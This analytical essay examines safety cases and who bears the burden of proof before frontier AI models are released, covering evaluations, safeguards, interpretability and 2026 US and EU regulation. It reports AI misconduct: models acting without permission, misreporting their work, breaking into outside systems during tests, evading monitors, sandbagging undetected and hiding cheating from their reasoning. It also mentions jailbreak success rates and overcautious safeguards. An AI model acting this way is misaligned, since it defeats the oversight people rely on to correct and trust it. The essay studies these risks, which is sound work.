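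Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time, because a model's abilities can grow after release as people find better ways to instruct it and connect it to new software. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of such improvements and some further training, and requires a new safety case once the model has used up that margin. Suppose the red line is 50% on a set of difficult tasks, and a year's improvements typically add 15 percentage points. A model that scores 25% passes because its projected score is 40%, but a successor that scores 40% fails because its projected score is 55%.

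In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rely on an inability argument for cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened its controls before anyone had established that Astra had these abilities. An inconclusive result thus counted against the model, as it should when the burden of proof is on the proponent.

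The result was inconclusive only briefly. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI had released its first model at the level below, "High", only in February. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

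### Safeguards and behaviour

A developer whose model has a dangerous ability must show that criminals can't use that ability and that the model won't use it without permission. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Much of its published evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship.

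| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing the task | 56% of tests | Never |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

The second test imitates an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The last figure comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

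These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but a safety case has to show that it behaves well enough. If each attempt to get past Astra's refusals has an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tries eight times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures. OpenAI therefore adds separate programs that check requests, and watches risky accounts more closely. These layers help less if they miss the same requests.

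Astra's clean result in the second test can't rule out rare failures, and it is weaker evidence if Astra recognised some of the trials as tests.

Safeguards also hinder people with legitimate reasons to use the model. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop honest work, including defending computers against attack. A complete case would include those losses, as Sunstein argued for regulation in general.

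Good behaviour in one model is weak evidence that the next will behave well. OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra but cancelled the release in September. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the new model was less honest about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Abilities usually grow from one version to the next, so a developer can predict roughly when it will no longer be able to argue that its models lack the ability to cause harm, but behaviour can get worse without a trend that would make the change predictable.

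### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the chain of thought includes a plan to cheat, a monitor can catch it. Developers call a model "monitorable" if its reasoning and actions reliably reveal its mistakes and misconduct.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, even though it looks like an explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Babic and colleagues had warned doctors about the same problem with explanations of diagnostic software.

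Training can make a model's cheating harder to detect. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it learned to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI now advises developers to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

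OpenAI had also found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which was a reason to trust those chains as evidence. That reason is weaker for Astra. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

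OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra conceals messages in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and concludes that developers need ways to audit a model other than reading its reasoning.

The value of a clean record depends on how much misbehavior monitors would catch. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model misbehaves in secret. If monitors would catch 90% of such models and never flag a safe one, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch only half, it lowers the chance to about 5%. If monitors are less likely to catch misbehavior in a new model than in the old one, a developer could therefore have weaker evidence that the new model is safe, even if both have clean records.

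### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also try to explain a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. This is called interpretability. Wasil and colleagues proposed a demanding test for it. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions and others to follow them only when watched, then choose situations in which all the models behave identically. Investigators would have to tell the two kinds apart by examining their internals. A method that passed this test would help with METR's worry about a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

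In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to weights and training data. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also searched the training data, and the experiment involved only one planted goal in one model.

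Anthropic also used interpretability that year to study models that recognise tests. When its researchers suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. They could not have found this by observing its ordinary answers.

The most practical use of a model's internals so far is monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token (word or piece of a word) it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The whole system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

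A classifier that learns to recognise patterns from examples can be useful without explaining anything. Its developer therefore needs outcome evidence that it works, and it may miss an unfamiliar failure that doesn't resemble any of the examples. Interpretability can currently give AI developers clues and warnings, but it can't let them predict how a new design will behave, as a structural engineer can.

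### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without most of the method behind it. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when design begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and record which risks remain and who accepted them. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its development, and testing is only one step.

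Critics argue that most AI safety cases begin with a finished model and conclude that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. The result can be "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They cite a published template that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why those results would be enough.

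The criticism of timing is fair, because a developer that looks for problems only after spending heavily on training has a strong incentive not to find any. But AI developers would get less from the engineers' method than aircraft makers do. An engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade changes the risk of a fracture, whereas an AI developer that removes dangerous material from the training data has to test the finished model to learn how much that helped. Feakins and colleagues accept that the quantity of data makes it impossible to design out some dangerous knowledge completely.

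Other difficulties come from how people use these models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems into three types: questions on which scientists disagree, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and agreed practices that are carried out poorly. Risk managers normally start from a product's intended use, for example, but a frontier model has no single use. Developers also have to anticipate misuse, and Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for this are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A safety case covering anyone with an account and any purpose therefore starts with a large gap in its list of hazards.

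### Grading the developers' frameworks

Since 2024, a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, which are general policies for managing severe risks. A safety case applies to one system, and in it the company must justify its framework and show that it followed it. For example, if the framework permits release below a certain score, the company must explain why models below that score are safe.

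*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, OpenAI's scored 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

Reviewers looked specifically for proof that safeguards were sufficient, but no company had shown that its security or its protections against misuse would meet its own thresholds. The highest score for such proof was 50% for security, which Amazon earned by mathematically verifying some of its measures, and 25% for protections against misuse. No company set a measurable target for those protections, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to get past them. OpenAI's later figure of 91.5% for Astra's refusals is useful, but without a target set beforehand, outsiders can't tell what result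 would have stopped the release.

The companies' weakest measures for reducing risk were those against loss of control over a model, with a median score of 6%. The companies also scored between 0% and 10% on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, a serious weakness for a technology whose failure modes are unknown.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grades have limits. They assessed what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company could score well by promising more than it does, and careful work would score badly if it was described vaguely. The standard was deliberately ambitious, and even a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 54%. Anthropic's grade is also out of date, because the company replaced its framework in February 2026.

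### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has since accepted part of the engineers' argument. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star". It said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

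Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. Someone outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a newly discovered problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

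The dissenting report is a sensible remedy for paper safety because it gives someone the job of finding mistakes. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. Mowshowitz doubted the plan would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would be a great improvement.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November 18. It also describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on isolating models from the internet. This argument for safety relies on containment, and it weakens as soon as the model is used for practical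 work outside the laboratory.

Outsiders have also begun to check some of the claims. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Goodfire, will study models' internals. Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
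3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's own work.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims cover training, testing and use, so they come closer to what Feakins and colleagues want than a test of a finished model does. Together they would also help with the model that behaves well only when watched, provided that the fourth claim holds. Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

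Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed limit of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of December 1, says that the test at the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that this gets harder as models improve. Astra did worse than Sol on that test. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

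## Who must prove what before an AI model is released?

When Altman and Brockman made their proposal, no US statute required a developer to show that a model was safe before releasing it. The government had still intervened in releases, without a published standard for what the developers had to prove. In June 2026 it made Anthropic suspend two models days after their launch, and OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

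The table compares the main rules and proposals as they stood in the first week of December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Who must show what | Standard | Before or after release | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer must test the model and reduce its risks; the European Commission must justify stepping in | "Serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can demand extra safeguards | Duties begin before release; the Commission can act afterwards | The model stays on the market |
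| California, New York and Illinois laws (enacted) | The developer must publish its safety policy and report incidents | None for safety itself | Both | The developer may release |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Developers may give the government early access | Unpublished | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Release on paper, but officials have held models back |
| Amodei's essay (June) | An outside tester assesses the model | "High standards of safety" | Before, with a power to reverse a release | Unclear |
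| Hassabis's plan (July) | The developer submits the model to a standards body | A published set of tests | Up to 30 days before | Release at first; later, no release in the United States |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge that the model is dangerous | Foreseeable, imminent danger of very large harm | Both | The developer may release |
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | The developer must obtain approval | Left to a new regulator | Before | No release |
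| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | The model must meet government standards in government tests | Left to the government | Before internal or public use | Depends on how the standards treat missing results |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | The Homeland Security Department decides whether to order a shutdown | A reportable incident | After | The system keeps running |

### Europe and three American states

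The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to seek approval for a general-purpose model. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic" risks, and it requires the developer to test the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but it has to substantiate its argument that the model doesn't pose such risks.

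The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can demand extra safeguards only if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. Developers therefore have the burden of producing evidence, but the Commission has to find a problem before it can intervene.

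The American states require less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risks and follow it, but lets them decide what the policy says. It therefore imposes a burden of production but no burden of persuasion.

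State laws also use computing power to decide which models to cover. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the states' threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts such thresholds as a first screen because a developer knows how much computing a model will use before training starts. But they are a poor measure of danger, since better methods produce the same ability with less computing, and a small amount of further training can add abilities without crossing the threshold.

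### Executive Order 14409 and the summer of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order describes this framework as voluntary and states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

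On June 12, 2026, Anthropic halted access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department told it to suspend access by every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had just launched. Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned the next day. The research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

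Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious. In its account, reported by TechCentral, the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix the mistakes. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic showed that less capable rival models could do the same. If that account is right, the evidence for the order was weak, because only harm beyond what people could already do with other models counts. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own case for outsiders to compare.

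GPT-5.6 came next, and according to De Mooy, only selected organisations could use it for two weeks. By August, about 100 organisations had been approved to use restricted models, and nobody had published the criteria for approval.

Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who now works at OpenAI, objected in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a company had to do to get it. He argued that the answer to every request for a general release would be "no" until someone wrote a standard. This is van den Belt's objection to shifting the burden of proof without setting a standard.

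Ball's prediction was too strong. Officials eventually allowed both companies' releases: Anthropic's models returned after 19 days, and GPT-5.6 went on general release. But a weaker version of his complaint holds, because without a standard, officials could have refused on the same evidence.

An unpublished standard also weakens the incentive to make a model safer. Suppose a release is worth 100 to a developer, and safety work costing 10 would raise the chance of approval from 50% to 90% under a published standard. The work raises the developer's expected profit from 50 to 80. If the developer can't tell what officials want, and the same work leaves the chance of approval at 50%, the work lowers expected profit from 50 to 40.

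De Mooy accepts that the government may review powerful models before release and keep its test methods secret. She wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, give written reasons and allow appeals. She would also set a time limit for the review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials cited a specific legal power to stop it.

The 1938 drug act had a similar deadline, which Kelsey postponed in the thalidomide case by finding the application incomplete. If AI models had a deadline, regulators would need a similar power to pause it when a developer's evidence is inadequate. Otherwise a company could win approval by answering questions slowly. But officials could also use that power to delay a model indefinitely, so the law would have to define a complete application.

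As of October 13, the administration had still not released the framework, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The companies' September accord with Trump is also voluntary, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes its main measures as internal and external safety audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors.

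### Two plans for testing before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had supported laws that required only transparency, because he thought early rules might miss the real dangers. By June 2026 he considered the dangers clear enough for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. He would require outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations inspected by the government could run the tests.

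Amodei's essay doesn't make clear whether a model should be released when safety tests are inconclusive. In one passage, he would block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high standards of safety. In his list of proposals, the government may block a model if an assessment finds that its risks are unacceptable. Testers might spend a month trying to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and still not know. Under the first rule, the model would be blocked because it has not met a high standard, but under the second it would be released because nobody has found an unacceptable risk.

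Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a different plan in July. He proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. AI companies would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers could submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

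Under this sequence, the test must be shown to work before the developer has to prove anything. That order makes sense because even a fairly accurate test can block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose 5 in 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it will block 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones on average, so about two-thirds of the models it blocks will be safe. That could still be worthwhile if the dangerous models would do enormous harm, but a regulator can't judge that without knowing the test's error rates.

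The plan's weakness is its first stage, when a developer can fail the tests and still release the model. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in TechCentral that this matters because international bodies that set standards for banks worked only when countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026 but gives no date for the second stage. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all welcomed the plan, which is unsurprising because its early stage requires little of them.

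### Anthropic's draft bill

In October the news site Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Reports by Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describe the procedure:

1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess each frontier developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the pay doesn't depend on the result.
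2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill tells the department within 72 hours.
3. The department takes the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C.
4. The judge decides whether to halt the model.

The department has to show a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model will kill or severely injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use.

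This places the burden of persuasion on the government. Developers have to supply evidence by giving evaluators access, but if the judge remains undecided, the model stays available.

Anthropic defends the bill as a whole, not just its burden of proof. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, that the bill would make developers test their models and publish the findings, and would let the government block dangerous releases. Officials would therefore have evidence to take to court. Amodei adds in his essay that any such power needs safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

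The June order makes that concern easy to understand. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and some people suspected a link to the Department of War's February decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A judge would have made the Commerce Department explain what Fable 5 could do that its rivals could not, and if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department would almost certainly have lost.

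Critics object first to the thresholds. Business Today notes that none of the recent incidents, in which AI agents escaped test environments and probed outside networks, caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They are warnings of what a model might do later, but a court could easily find that they don't show an imminent danger. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that a company subject to the rules wrote them. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, a step many Democrats oppose.

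A deeper problem is that the word "foreseeable" would make less understood models harder to stop. Commerce would have to foresee how a model might cause a disaster, although the model's own developer can't list its failure modes. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, but Commerce would lose in court if it relied on the same finding, because the developer would have the benefit of the doubt.

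Comparing the harm from each possible mistake suggests a different standard. Suppose releasing a model would save 50 lives (B) if it is safe and kill 1,000 people (H) if it is not. Under the rule p < B/(B + H), release makes sense only if the chance that the model is unsafe (p) is below 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. A judge who takes "imminent danger" to mean harm that will probably happen would allow the release even at a 40% chance, when the expected loss is 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 50 = 370 lives. The bill could avoid this result and still have a judge decide if it let Commerce win with evidence of a much smaller chance of disaster.

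Anthropic's objections may have affected another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company reportedly opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, but wanted companies to disclose risks publicly.

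### The bills in Congress

By December, members of Congress had gone further than either Anthropic or Hassabis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug licensing, because no covered model could be released without approval. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even the company's own staff could use them. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, and would make developers liable for unintended actions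 their models take against other people.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. That delay is a serious problem because several new models could appear in that time.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would intervene only after something goes wrong. Operators would have to report serious incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) identifies a gap in the bill, which covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging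 Face breach, but that breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would go furthest. It would require AI companies to hold a public charter and high-risk systems to be shown safe in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

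None of this is law, and much of it may never become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for frontier safety rules in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

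### A developer applies its own standard

OpenAI voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. The company accepted the burden of proof and gave up revenue when the model failed to meet it.

The case is good evidence that a developer can decide not to release its own model, but weaker evidence that developers will do so regularly. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face breach and was facing investigations, so a release that went wrong would have been unusually damaging. Outsiders also don't know what result would have been good enough for release, and they hear about cancelled models more often than about models released despite doubts.

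A rival with a similar model might have chosen differently. If five companies each have a model with the same defect, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding it, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Voluntary restraint protects the public only if even the least cautious company withholds its model, which is the main argument for a rule that applies to every company.

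### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads with the backing of about thirty governments, says lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma." If they act on early, limited evidence, their rules may prove useless or harmful. If they wait for strong evidence, a dangerous ability may arrive before any protection does. Amodei describes a related difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to control them easily.

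California requires companies to produce the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Randall's rule would support this even if the evidence of danger were modest, because a reporting duty yields a lot of information and is a light burden if the danger turns out to be small.

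The approach works only if somebody uses the evidence in time. Incident reports arrive after the incident, and SB 53 gives the state no licence to revoke if a report is alarming. The approach also depends on companies noticing what their models do. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it learns of serious incidents, and acknowledges that further measures will be needed after the law.

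A legislature could avoid part of the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger stricter rules. For example, it could let developers release models freely until evaluators find a specified hacking ability, and then require approval for every model that has it. OpenAI's policy already works roughly like this. Choosing the trigger is difficult before anyone knows which abilities will matter, so De Mooy wants officials to have the authority to update it.

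### An "FDA for AI"

In early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the planned review of AI models to the FDA. Other officials played the comparison down. Later that month, Trump called off the signing of a first version of the order, although the review in that version was also voluntary. Sriram Krishnan, then the senior White House adviser on AI, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

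The usual arguments for making a drug company show that a drug is safe before selling it also apply to AI developers. Developers know their products best, and they have more reason to look for dangers if they can't sell until they have looked. The public has, if anything, a stronger claim to protection from AI models than from drugs, since most people who take a drug have agreed to take it.

This case is stronger because AI models are poorly understood. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. The FDA already asks for well-controlled trials when it judges products whose workings are unexplained.

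The comparison is also weakest for those trials, because a general-purpose model has no short list of uses to test. A regulator could approve models only for particular uses, but a developer would struggle to stop users from asking about something else. Amodei avoids part of this problem by limiting the tests to four severe risks, so his regulator would only have to decide whether a model is too dangerous.

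Delay is another difficulty. Amodei says that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, while Ball says that a developer earns back much of the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a one-month review uses up about a sixth of it. The developer loses less if the review delays every competitor equally, because rival models also arrive a month late, and loses most when some competitors don't have to wait.

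Ball also argues that developers can learn to make models safe only by watching large numbers of people use them. He thinks Anthropic could have improved Fable 5's overcautious safeguards quickly if the government had left the model on the market. But drug companies also learn from use, and the law makes them start with small trials. A regulator could similarly let a developer release a model to a thousand users, then a hundred thousand, and ask for results at each step, which would slow the learning but not prevent it.

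Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, argues that the administration's review lacks what makes the FDA legitimate. Congress created the FDA, which consults the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be sued. The NSA works in secret, and its job is to protect the United States, not users in general. This objection counts against the review Trump set up but supports an open, civilian version.

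Amodei wants stricter rules for AI and looser ones for drugs that AI helps design. He expects these drugs to work better and have fewer side effects, and he asks regulators to decide now what would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. The two positions are consistent if AI makes drugs less risky while becoming riskier itself. But it is still a forecast that AI will make drugs less risky, and most drugs that enter development fail. Regulators have good reason to write the standard early, as he asks, and to relax their scrutiny only after AI-designed drugs have met it.

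### Competition with China

Trump told reporters that he called off the May signing because the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. If American reviews hold models back, customers may turn to Chinese ones, and the Chinese government may gain military and economic advantages that safety tests do not measure.

How much a review narrows the American lead depends on how long it delays release. In January, Hassabis put China about six months behind the United States in frontier AI. If a review holds back each American model for 30 days, the lead in released models shrinks from six months to five. It doesn't shrink further with each new model, as long as developers can train the next one while officials examine the last. A six-month review would eliminate that lead, and even a short one could slow development if it cut the revenue that pays for training.

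Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially the published ones that customers can run themselves, would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. But he thought no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider its restrictions. The June order also shows that the government will accept some cost to American companies when it is worried enough about security.

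David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, drew another conclusion from the competition. In May he predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and argued that the United States should strengthen its computer systems instead of constraining its companies. The two policies can work together. Holding back an American model for a few months is useful only if banks and hospitals use the time to repair the flaws it can find. The executive order provides for early access by trusted partners for that purpose.

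Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever it came from, but he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. The US government could ban American companies from offering an untested Chinese model, but it could not recall the weights once a developer such as Zhipu had published them. An American refusal to approve a model would therefore keep a dangerous ability out of circulation only until someone published a comparable model.
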